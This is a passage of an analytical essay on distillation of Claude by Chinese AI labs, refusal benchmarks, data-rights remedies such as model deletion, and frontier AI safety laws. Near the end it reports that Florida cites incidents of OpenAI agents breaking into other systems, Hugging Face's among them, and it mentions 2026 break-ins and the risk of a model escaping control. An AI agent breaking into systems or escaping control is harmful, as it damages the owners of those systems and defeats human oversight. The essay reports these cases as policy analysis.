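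| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, control of a computer |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

MiniMax accounted for almost four fifths of the traffic and DeepSeek for about 1 percent. The companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with ordinary customers'. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and technical records attached to the requests. Some of these records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its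 release.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and it says that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". Elsewhere in the announcement, it says without qualification that they lack necessary safeguards. It reports no test of whether DeepSeek's, Moonshot's or MiniMax's models refuse such requests.

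None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. OpenAI had made a similar complaint to a congressional committee on 12 February. According to Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and had used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions. Two American companies have described similar conduct by DeepSeek, but both compete with it.

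In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). That is more than the three earlier campaigns combined. In July, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable model to build Kimi K3. He didn't explain how the government knew, and Moonshot didn't answer a request for comment before publication (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*).

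### How much the copied answers teach

In the original form of distillation, the new model (the student) learns from all the probabilities that an existing model (the teacher) assigns, and not only from the words the teacher writes. The penalty for each token is

penalty = −Σ q(y) log p(y)

where q(y) is the teacher's probability for each possible next token y, p(y) is the student's, and the sum runs over all the possible tokens. If a teacher considers one word 60 percent likely and another 40 percent, the student learns both figures at once.

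A customer of Claude sees only the finished text, so a student model has to train on it like any other text, with a penalty of −log p for each token Claude chose. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and describes modern distillation as a kind of synthetic data. Such text is still useful because it can show a complete and well-organized solution to a hard problem.

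Lambert assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, that gives

16.4 million × 10,000 to 25,000 = about 160 to 410 billion tokens

which he rounded to between 150 and 400 billion. By comparison, his team had about 20 billion tokens of example answers for the post-training of an open model called Olmo 3. He thought the Chinese companies had collected enough to improve their models' post-training meaningfully. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to less than 4 billion tokens on the same assumption, and he expected them to have a negligible effect.

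Even so, Lambert doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in what the Chinese models can do. He gives several reasons:

- Another model's answers are hard to use well. Researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher's outputs makes a student worse, and the best teacher is sometimes a smaller model.
- Reinforcement learning now does more of the work. A model has to produce its own attempts at each task, and generating these takes most of the computing, so a rival's answers can't replace them.
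- Other models soon catch up with any one teacher. Claude was unusually good at working as an agent in early 2026, but Lambert expected this advantage to shrink within months.

In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he concludes that distillation is becoming less important. He still thinks it helps when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics, and needs some good solutions to start from.

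The US government takes almost the opposite view. The NSA, CISA and FBI say distillation is "the core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy and greatly shortens their development times. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Yet the volume they report, billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, is no larger than Lambert's estimate. A developer can also put great effort into a campaign that helps only a little.

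The agencies' account of DeepSeek lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but the list as written can't show what made R1 a strong model.

The agencies disagree with Lambert most directly about Kimi K3. They say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train it, whereas Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no impact because it appeared too late. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot was already promoting K3 by 22 July. A model of K3's size, 2.8 trillion parameters, could hardly have completed most of its training in that time, so Fable 5's answers could have entered only the last stages. Moonshot may well have collected them anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting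 and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one illicit distillation case involving its most advanced classes of model.

Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Anthropic loses customers to cheaper Chinese models, and Lambert builds open models in a field where training on other models' outputs is routine. Anthropic's counts are also incomplete because it can count only what it detects on its own systems. An experiment with two copies of one pretrained model would settle the matter. Only one copy would train on the rival's answers, and then both would go through the same reinforcement learning. Tests of hacking skill or biological knowledge could then show how much danger the answers added. The companies that hold the data have not published such an experiment.

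### Whether the accused models refuse less

Researchers have measured how several of these models respond to dangerous requests. The Future of Life Institute gathered results from four tests that bear on the claim about safeguards:

- HarmBench measures resistance to attempts to elicit harmful answers.
- AIR-Bench measures how often a model properly refuses requests that conflict with government rules or company policies.
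- The virology test uses expert questions that a model ought to refuse. The Index calls the result a refusal rate but counts it in an average where lower is better, so it appears to be the share of questions the model did *not* refuse.
- Agent Red Teaming measures how easily attackers can misuse or manipulate a model that is acting as an agent.

| Model | HarmBench (higher is safer) | AIR-Bench (higher is safer) | Virology (lower is safer) | Agent Red Teaming (lower is safer) |
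|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 42.3 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 84.0 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 99.5 | 68.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 43.9 | 90.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.68 | 0.78 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 98.4 | 75.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max (Alibaba) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 99.5 | Not available |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 100.0 | 90.9 |

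DeepSeek's results fit Anthropic's prediction best. Its model did much worse than the American models on HarmBench and apparently refused none of the hazardous virology questions. Alibaba, which is accused of the largest campaign, is the clearest counterexample. Its model matched GPT-5.5 on HarmBench and had the highest average on the wider set of safety tests that includes HarmBench.

An accusation of distillation is a poor guide to how easily a model can be misused. The three Chinese models averaged 0.82 on HarmBench and 0.86 on AIR-Bench, while the four American models averaged 0.93 and 0.83. Nearly all the models, including Google's, were weak on virology. Mistral's model did worst on both refusal tests, though the US agencies don't accuse Mistral of anything.

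The Index leaves out the most relevant companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, which were responsible for 99 percent of the exchanges in Anthropic's February account. It is also unclear how much Claude text went into the models that the Index does cover. The results for Alibaba's Qwen date from May 2026, when the campaign that Anthropic attributes to the company was still going on, although the agencies say that Alibaba had already distilled earlier Claude models in late 2025.

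Anthropic's claim has a plausible mechanism. A student model learns from the answers its developer collects, so a developer who asks only about programming will collect few refusals for the student to imitate. But the outcome would be the same if the developer had paid for the answers under a licence that allowed training. A developer who wanted safeguards could ask the teacher model thousands of dangerous questions and train the student on its refusals. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek did something similar for another purpose, using Claude to write harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid censored subjects.

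Lawful distillation is common, and it doesn't seem to remove safeguards by itself. Anthropic notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. They then give the smaller models safety training. A company that distils its own model can reuse the examples it wrote to teach the original to refuse requests, while an outsider has to recreate them. That could put an unauthorized distiller at a disadvantage, but how much it matters depends on whether the distiller wants the safeguards. Nobody has published a comparison of authorized and unauthorized distillations of the same model.

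Releasing a model's parameters is a much better-established way to lose safeguards, because anyone can then train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards on the advanced models that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have released, or on older open models from Meta and xAI. Anthropic warns that open release would multiply the risk from distilled models. Most of that extra risk comes from the release and would exist even if the developer had written all the training data itself.

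### Theft, fraud and hypocrisy

Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that distillation is not legally theft, though politicians and companies often call it that. The distiller never obtains the model's parameters or code. American copyright protects AI-generated text only if a human author contributed enough to it. A company that sells access to a model can hardly claim the model's answers as trade secrets when any customer can get them.

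The trade-secret point is weaker than the rest. Sokhansanj concedes that the case would be different if distillers had obtained complete hidden reasoning, but says there is no evidence that they did. Lambert, however, says the normal way to make such training data useful is to extract reasoning text from the model against the provider's wishes. Anthropic says that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, but does not say how far Moonshot succeeded.

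Distillation can violate data rights without being theft. It often breaches the provider's terms, as hiQ's copying breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Such a breach doesn't usually violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the law concerns what people may access, not why they access it. But Sokhansanj thinks the Act could apply to someone who uses false identities to regain access after the provider has cut them off. Anthropic's account describes this sort of conduct, with resellers replacing each banned account with a new one.

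Fraud of this kind is stronger evidence that a developer neglects safeguards than an ordinary breach of terms is. A company that sets up thousands of false accounts knows that it is evading a rule, whereas one that copies an open web page may sincerely believe the law allows it. Still, a company's deception of a competitor is weak evidence about how it tests for biological risks, and the benchmark results show that such deception and neglect of safeguards do not consistently go together.

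The accusers have also taken other people's work. Fortune (2026) mentioned Anthropic's own piracy settlement alongside the company's complaint, and Johnson notes that critics say American companies built their models on content taken almost entirely without consent or payment. Distillation also happens outside China. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

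Hypocrisy doesn't make the accusations false, and the cases differ. Anthropic didn't invent identities to download its pirated books, but a judge has ruled that its pirated library was not fair use, while the accusations against the Chinese companies rest on statements by their competitors and the US government. Anyone who treats unauthorized distillation as a sign of carelessness about safety would need to explain why Anthropic's piracy wasn't one too. They could answer that Anthropic's safety work should be judged by examining it directly, but then Moonshot's should be judged the same way.

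Sokhansanj similarly calls on the government to find out whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities, whether it transfers safeguards or strips them away, and whether existing open-weight models already offer the same help. He suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, do this work before Congress adopts stronger measures.

### The American response

Congress has moved slowly. Its main bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would use sanctions and export controls against foreign companies that extract American models' abilities. In July 2026 the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026) that the House of Representatives had passed the bill. Later that month 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reported only that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it without objection. Sokhansanj also describes a committee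 vote, in April. The Chinese site probably mistook that vote for one by the whole House.

The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Hansen argues that the bill would give American companies more time to develop their models safely. This assumes they would use the extra time for safety work, and the weakened pledges to pause give some reason to doubt that.

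Critics quoted by 何 object that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. Companies write those terms and can change them at any time, so a private contract could determine whom the government punishes. The critics want punishment to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it names, and to protect open-source development and safety research.

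Other measures have been milder. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a separate bipartisan bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write guidance on distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put the accused companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organizations it names. Zhou adds that Anthropic had stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, a change that makes Claude's reasoning harder to extract.

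The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful as training data, but this could also make the distillers' models less safe. If the altered answers gave subtly wrong advice on medicine or computer security, they would resemble the harmful examples that made models misbehave on unrelated subjects in the experiments on emergent misalignment. A distiller who didn't notice might then release the resulting model to the public. Shorter or less detailed answers would carry less of that risk.

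## Whether enforcing data rights would reduce the danger

Enforcing data law could make AI less dangerous even if all four premises are false. In 1974 the United States limited drivers to 55 miles an hour to save oil, and road deaths fell by about a sixth that year, partly because people drove more slowly. Copyright and privacy laws could likewise slow the development of dangerous AI, although legislators wrote them for other purposes. The effect depends on what a court or regulator orders and how the developer responds.

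### What each remedy does to a model

Damages do not change the model, but they take money that the developer could have spent on chips and staff, so their effect depends on the amount. US copyright law allows awards of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The maximum for the 482,460 works in the Anthropic settlement was about $72 billion, which would probably have ruined the company. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion in the same month that it announced $13 billion of new investment.

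An order to delete files stops the developer from training future models on those copies, but it doesn't remove what existing models have learned. A developer that has bought the same books loses very little.

Deleting a model removes its parameters, and therefore its abilities, from the developer's own computers. Anyone who has downloaded the parameters still has them, and models distilled from the original keep the abilities they learned from it. The developer also keeps its engineers, code and knowledge of what worked.

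A regulator can order a company to stop training a model or offering it to the public until the company meets some condition. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. OpenAI restored it after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. Those were reasonable conditions for a privacy regulator to set, but they didn't limit what the model could do.

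### The Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders

Deleting the model sounds like the most useful remedy for safety, and American regulators have used it since 2019. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, calls it algorithmic disgorgement, after the older remedy of making wrongdoers give up their profits. Lee (2025) counts at least ten cases in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, and the law firm Locke Lord (2024) describes several of the early ones.

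| Year | Company | Data behind the models to be deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy | Profiles of more than 50 million Facebook users |
| 2021 | Everalbum, a photo-storage company | Users' photographs |
| 2022 | WW, formerly Weight Watchers | Information about children who used its Kurbo diet app |
| 2023 | Edmodo, an online education platform | Information about pupils |
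| 2023 | Ring, a maker of home cameras | Customers' videos |
| 2023 | Rite Aid, a chain of pharmacies | Pictures of shoppers |
| 2024 | Avast, Cerebral and X-Mode | Browsing histories, patients' details and phone locations |

Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a commissioner as saying that, before Everalbum, the FTC had let companies that broke data protection law keep technology built on ill-gotten data. Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* explains that the Kurbo case was the first to make a company give up such technology under the federal children's privacy law. After the Ring settlement and another with Amazon over its Alexa voice assistant, commissioner Alvaro Bedoya wrote that "machine learning is no excuse to break the law", which CyberScoop reported as a warning to AI companies.

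These systems were small and specialized. Published accounts of the orders don't give the models' sizes, but a common design for recognizing faces has about 65 million parameters. The language model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 40,000 times as many. No regulator or court appears to have ordered anyone to delete a leading language model, although the *New York Times* asked for that in its 2023 copyright suit against OpenAI. The FTC's cases were all settlements except the one against Cambridge Analytica, which had already shut down and didn't contest the order. A company with billions of dollars at stake would be more likely to fight, and Lee notes that some lawyers doubt the FTC could impose the remedy on a company that refused to settle.

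The Everalbum case shows that deleting models may change little. The order gave Everalbum ninety days to delete the offending models, and in January 2022 the company confirmed that it had done so, according to Mintz (2024). By then it had become Paravision, a face-recognition business, and had said that its newest model, released in 2020, used none of the app's photographs. It continued to sell face recognition despite the order.

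Deletion can also come very late. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave almost three million users' photographs to the AI company Clarifai without telling the users. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026, but nobody paid a fine and the settlement did not require Clarifai to delete anything (Riverfront Times, *Your 2014 OkCupid Profile Might Be Powering Facial Recognition Tech*). Clarifai certified in April that it had deleted the photographs, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them (The Next Web, *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*). A twelve-year wait would make the remedy almost meaningless for language models, which can go out of use much sooner. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, less than two years after the Clarkson Law Firm had asked a court to restrain it.

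The Rite Aid case comes closest to being about safety, because the FTC objected to how the company used its system. Rite Aid bought face-recognition software to spot suspected shoplifters. Among other failures, the system matched a Black woman with a picture of someone the staff had described as "a white lady with blonde hair". The deletion order covered models built from the pictures Rite Aid had collected. Lee observes that these might not include the model that made the false matches. A separate part of the settlement dealt with the danger directly by banning Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years.

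Regulators elsewhere have begun to order deletion too. In January 2025, according to Lee, South Korea's privacy commission ordered the payments company Alipay to destroy a model that predicted which customers would run short of money. Alipay had built the model with data about some 40 million people, which it received without their proper consent. Lee thinks deletion is often the wrong remedy, partly because destroying a model can hurt the many companies that may have built products on it more than it hurts the developer that broke the law.

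### When a breach carries over in Europe

European regulators have had to decide whether it is unlawful to use a model if its developer broke privacy law in training it. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, distinguished cases by who uses the model and whether it still contains personal data (EDPB, 2024).

| Who uses the model | Personal data still in it? | Effect of the original breach |
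|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | May make later use unlawful, depending on the case |
| Another company | Yes | May make later use unlawful, depending partly on whether that company checked the model's origins |
| Either | No | Doesn't make later use unlawful |

If a regulator orders the developer to delete the data, the developer also can't keep using that data in a model that contains it. When the developer relies on legitimate interest, the regulator should count the earlier breach when weighing the developer's interests against people's rights. A company that obtains the model from someone else must make its own checks, which should cover where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. How thorough the checks must be depends on the risk to the people whose data was used in training.

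Under the opinion, if a model no longer contains personal data, the regulation doesn't apply to running it, so the original breach doesn't affect later use. The developer has to demonstrate that the model is anonymous, not just assert it, and regulators can still punish the breach. But a model could meet this condition while retaining everything it had learned about virology or computer security, so a dangerous model can become lawful to use and remain just as dangerous.

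A regulator can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of a dataset. If that isn't possible, it can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both, provided the order is proportionate. It may consider whether retraining would fix the problem. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*, a commentary on the opinion, notes that removing data from a model that has already learned from it may be technically complex. That could make it harder for a developer to offer a milder remedy than deletion.

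When choosing a penalty, regulators may consider the risks to the people whose data was used, the gravity of the breach, the volume of data, and whether the penalty is feasible. The list does not include danger to other people, though the board says it is not exhaustive.

One passage gives developers a reason to adopt safeguards. In judging legitimate interest, regulators may ask how likely the model is to cause harm and whether the developer has limited the model's use for deepfakes, phishing or manipulation. Good safeguards could therefore help a developer show that its training was lawful. This links privacy law to safety, but only for developers that need legitimate interest as their legal basis.

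The opinion also shows why privacy law is an awkward way to limit capability, because the law is easiest to enforce where enforcement does least to reduce capability. Under the necessity test, a developer may not use personal data if a less intrusive method would achieve its purpose just as effectively. If a developer could build an equally capable model without the data, using the data would be unlawful, but banning it would not reduce the model's capability. If no substitute existed, a ban would make the model weaker, but the developer would also find it easier to pass the necessity test. People's rights could still outweigh the developer's interests at the next step.

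### European rulings since the opinion

Later developments in Europe have mostly favoured developers on privacy. In June 2024, Meta paused plans to train its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the Irish regulator intervened. In May 2025, a higher regional court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to block the training, finding that Meta could rely on legitimate interest, and Meta went ahead that month. The intervention delayed this use of the posts by about eleven months, and Meta's changes in the meantime concerned notices, objections and privacy protections.

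In September 2025 the European Court of Justice ruled that data with names replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people it describes. Two months later the European Commission proposed amending the General Data Protection Regulation to state that companies may develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest. It also proposed a narrower definition of personal data, which the data protection regulators urged legislators to reject.

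In copyright law, however, at least one court has found that a model can itself contain unlawful copies. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music-rights society, in a case about the lyrics of nine songs. It found that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that this was a form of copying not covered by the exception for text and data mining. Under that reasoning, the infringement can continue for as long as the model's parameters retain the lyrics. A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided in a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion that a model that doesn't store copies of its training pictures is not an infringing copy. Even the Munich approach depends on whether the model can reproduce a protected work, so a developer could comply by removing only the nine songs' lyrics from the model.

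### The case for data law as a brake

The best argument for enforcement is that data law already exists and carries heavy penalties. Legislators have spent years arguing over new AI laws, but authors can sue a company today for pirating their books. The $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle one such lawsuit is 1,500 times the highest fine for a single violation of California's main AI safety law. A series of such payments could make investors more cautious, especially about smaller companies.

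Compliance also takes time. If every developer had needed permission for every page, the most advanced models might have arrived about two years later, judging by the rough comparisons with Comma and Apertus. That would have left more time to develop better tests and safeguards. This is a good argument for enforcement if abilities are advancing faster than the means of controlling them, because almost any delay then has some value.

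But delay reduces danger only if somebody uses the time well. A company could spend a year negotiating with publishers without doing any extra safety testing, and it may then cut its testing short to make up the lost time. The break-ins of 2026 resulted partly from decisions about training and test environments. Licensing every book would not have corrected those decisions, and paying for the licences might have left less money for the people who could have corrected them.

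Records are a more dependable benefit of enforcement. Under European privacy law, developers are expected to be able to show that they complied, and the Board's opinion gives their business customers a reason to ask where the training data came from. An evaluator can use the same records to look for virology papers, leaked weapons designs or text from an untrustworthy source. A lawsuit, however, can make a developer less willing to disclose its data, as when Anthropic resisted putting on record which copies of books it had used for training. Routine record-keeping therefore seems more useful for safety than occasional large damages.

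### How developers could avoid the brake

A developer facing stricter rules can pay for licences, buy and scan books, have another model write training text, or rely more on reinforcement learning. Each option costs money and has limits, but with all of them available, most enforcement would not permanently reduce what a rich company can build. Clearview AI is an exception because no seller could have supplied photos of billions of people who had consented.

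Developers can also avoid a country's data rules by training elsewhere. Getty Images, which brought the London case about Stable Diffusion, dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. The European Union has tried to close this gap with its AI Act, which requires a company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including websites' opt-outs. According to the Act's preamble, this applies wherever the company trained the model. A developer willing to give up European customers could still avoid the rule.

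High compliance costs would favour the largest companies, and people seriously disagree about whether this would be bad for safety. Regulators would have fewer developers to watch, and those developers might feel less pressure to rush. But a few companies would control a powerful technology, and universities and non-profits would find it harder to build models for independent research. Data law wasn't designed to weigh these effects against each other, and people will weigh them differently depending on whether they are more worried about a race between many developers or about concentrated power.

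### OpenAI's warning about China

In March 2025 OpenAI took the argument about rivals further in a submission on the White House's planned AI strategy. If Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data and American companies lost the protection of fair use, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". On this view, strict copyright enforcement would give a rival government the lead without preventing anyone from building dangerous systems.

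More than 400 actors, musicians and film-makers responded within days with an open letter, arguing that AI companies had ample money and could negotiate licences as other industries do. If that is right, having to buy licences would make training more expensive for OpenAI but would not prevent it, contrary to what the company had implied.

Chinese law is less permissive than the submission implied, at least on paper. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to use lawful sources of training data, respect intellectual property, and obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it. Enforcement may well be weaker than in the United States. Data may also not have been the main constraint on Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the American ban on exporting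 advanced chips.

OpenAI's argument also depends on how much Chinese companies rely on distillation to copy American models. If they rely on it as heavily as the NSA, CISA and FBI believe, slower progress in America would slow them down too, because they would have less to copy. If distillation matters little, as Nathan Lambert thinks, they could catch up more easily.

The strongest part of OpenAI's argument is that a restriction in one country does less good if other countries don't adopt it. But this applies to any restriction, including a law requiring safety tests before release. It supports international agreements on AI at least as well as it supports an exception to copyright. It also doesn't show whether an American lead makes the world safer, which depends on what the leading companies do with that lead.

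### A laboratory that retrains

A simplified example shows what a deletion order might achieve. Suppose a laboratory has a model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, that can substantially help someone design a pathogen. A court finds that the laboratory took 8 percent of the training text unlawfully, including several virology journals, and orders it to delete the model. The laboratory complies fully and decides to train a replacement.

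By the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token, retraining takes

6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion = 1.8 × 10^25 operations

With 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, this would take about 52 days. At $2 per chip per hour, it would cost about $25 million.

If the laboratory leaves out the unlawful text, DeepMind's scaling formula predicts that average loss will rise by only 0.001 to 0.002. The new model might still answer questions about viruses less accurately, so the laboratory buys licences to the journals. If it then trains the replacement on the same text in the same way, the replacement will have essentially the same dangerous ability as the deleted model.

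Suppose that negotiating the licences takes six months, and that training and post-training take another four. The world is without this model for ten months, but people who wanted to misuse it might find another that is just as capable:

effective delay = months without the model × share of misusers with no equally good alternative

If four out of five would-be misusers could switch to a rival's model, the order would prevent about as much misuse as two months without any such model. That still has some value if the misuse could cause a pandemic. But the replacement would benefit from ten months of progress in training methods, so it might be more dangerous than the original.

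The result would be better if the laboratory ran out of money, or if the dangerous facts came from something it could not license, such as stolen weapons designs. It would be worse if the laboratory had already released the parameters, because deleting its own copy would change almost nothing. An order barring the laboratory from releasing *any* model with this ability until it had adequate safeguards would also cover the replacement, and a general rule to the same effect would cover a competitor's model.

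### Hunt v. OpenAI

A private citizen who wants that kind of order has to get a court to hear the case. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii who campaigns for AI safety, sued OpenAI in May 2025 and represented himself. He wanted the federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could show it had comprehensive safety measures in place. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he wrote that he was asking for safeguards the company itself had called for.

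Hunt's five claims included public nuisance, defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI replied that nuisance law doesn't cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). The judge dismissed the case on 17 September over standing, the rule that a federal plaintiff must have a personal stake in the case, and didn't decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*, 2025).

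To have standing, a plaintiff must show an actual or imminent injury, that the defendant caused it, and that the court can remedy it. The judge found that Hunt hadn't shown such an injury, or that the order he wanted would remedy it. Hunt had written that AI *could* disrupt jobs, *may* misrepresent Hawaiian culture and had the *potential* to worsen inequality. The judge found these harms too speculative, and no different for Hunt than for anyone else in Hawaii. She also quoted the remark from the Cousart dismissal that a court is not a town hall meeting, and found that Hunt's expertise in AI safety didn't give him a personal stake.

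The judge's point about remedies applies equally to using data law to reduce the danger. Even if she kept OpenAI out of Hawaii, similar companies with comparable systems could continue there. Hunt cited a Supreme Court case that let Massachusetts challenge federal inaction on greenhouse gases even though other sources of pollution would remain. The judge answered that Congress had specifically authorized that kind of challenge but nothing similar here. She let Hunt amend all but one of his claims. The exception relied on a doctrine about the duties of the state government, which OpenAI is not part of.

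An author whose book a company has copied usually has the concrete injury that Hunt lacked, so data cases get to court more easily, though not always. Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024) describes how two news organizations that had published more than 400,000 articles also lost for lack of standing, after suing under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act rather than for ordinary infringement. The plaintiffs most likely to get a hearing are people with a claim over their own data, and the remedies they can expect are designed to make up for the copying. Someone who seeks a remedy against catastrophe may have no injury to show until it is too late to prevent the harm.

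Governments are in a better position. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, and a federal judge later returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, arguing that the company can't properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

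The Florida motion addresses both data rights and safety, but as separate problems. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Uthmeier also wants to bar OpenAI from collecting data about children under 13 without their parents' consent. To show that new models are dangerous, however, he cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into other systems, including Hugging Face's. If the court granted only the request about children's data, it would protect the children's privacy, but OpenAI could still develop those models.

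### Laws aimed directly at danger

California and New York have passed laws specifically about the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The main safety duties in both laws apply regardless of how a developer obtained its data. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

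Under SB 53, these large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report. These duties don't depend on whether a developer paid for its training data. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted or personal material.

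These laws address the right problem but do little to slow developers. Both rely mainly on disclosure, and neither gives officials a general power to block a dangerous model. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million in either state, less than a large developer might spend on computing in a day. A copyright judgment could therefore delay a company more than a penalty under either safety law, even though the judgment would have nothing to do with whether the model is dangerous.

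The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers. The Commission can require a developer to reduce serious risks from a general-purpose model, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can use these powers even against a model trained entirely on licensed text.

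Safety laws also use imperfect measures of danger. The model in the retraining example could help design a pathogen, but neither American law would cover it because it took only 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train. The AI Act would presume that it belonged to the most advanced group, because the European threshold is ten times lower. Legislators can correct a threshold that misses dangerous models by lowering it or by adding tests of what a model can do. A similar change to copyright law would not help, since the laboratory in the example had a licence for all the data used in its second model.
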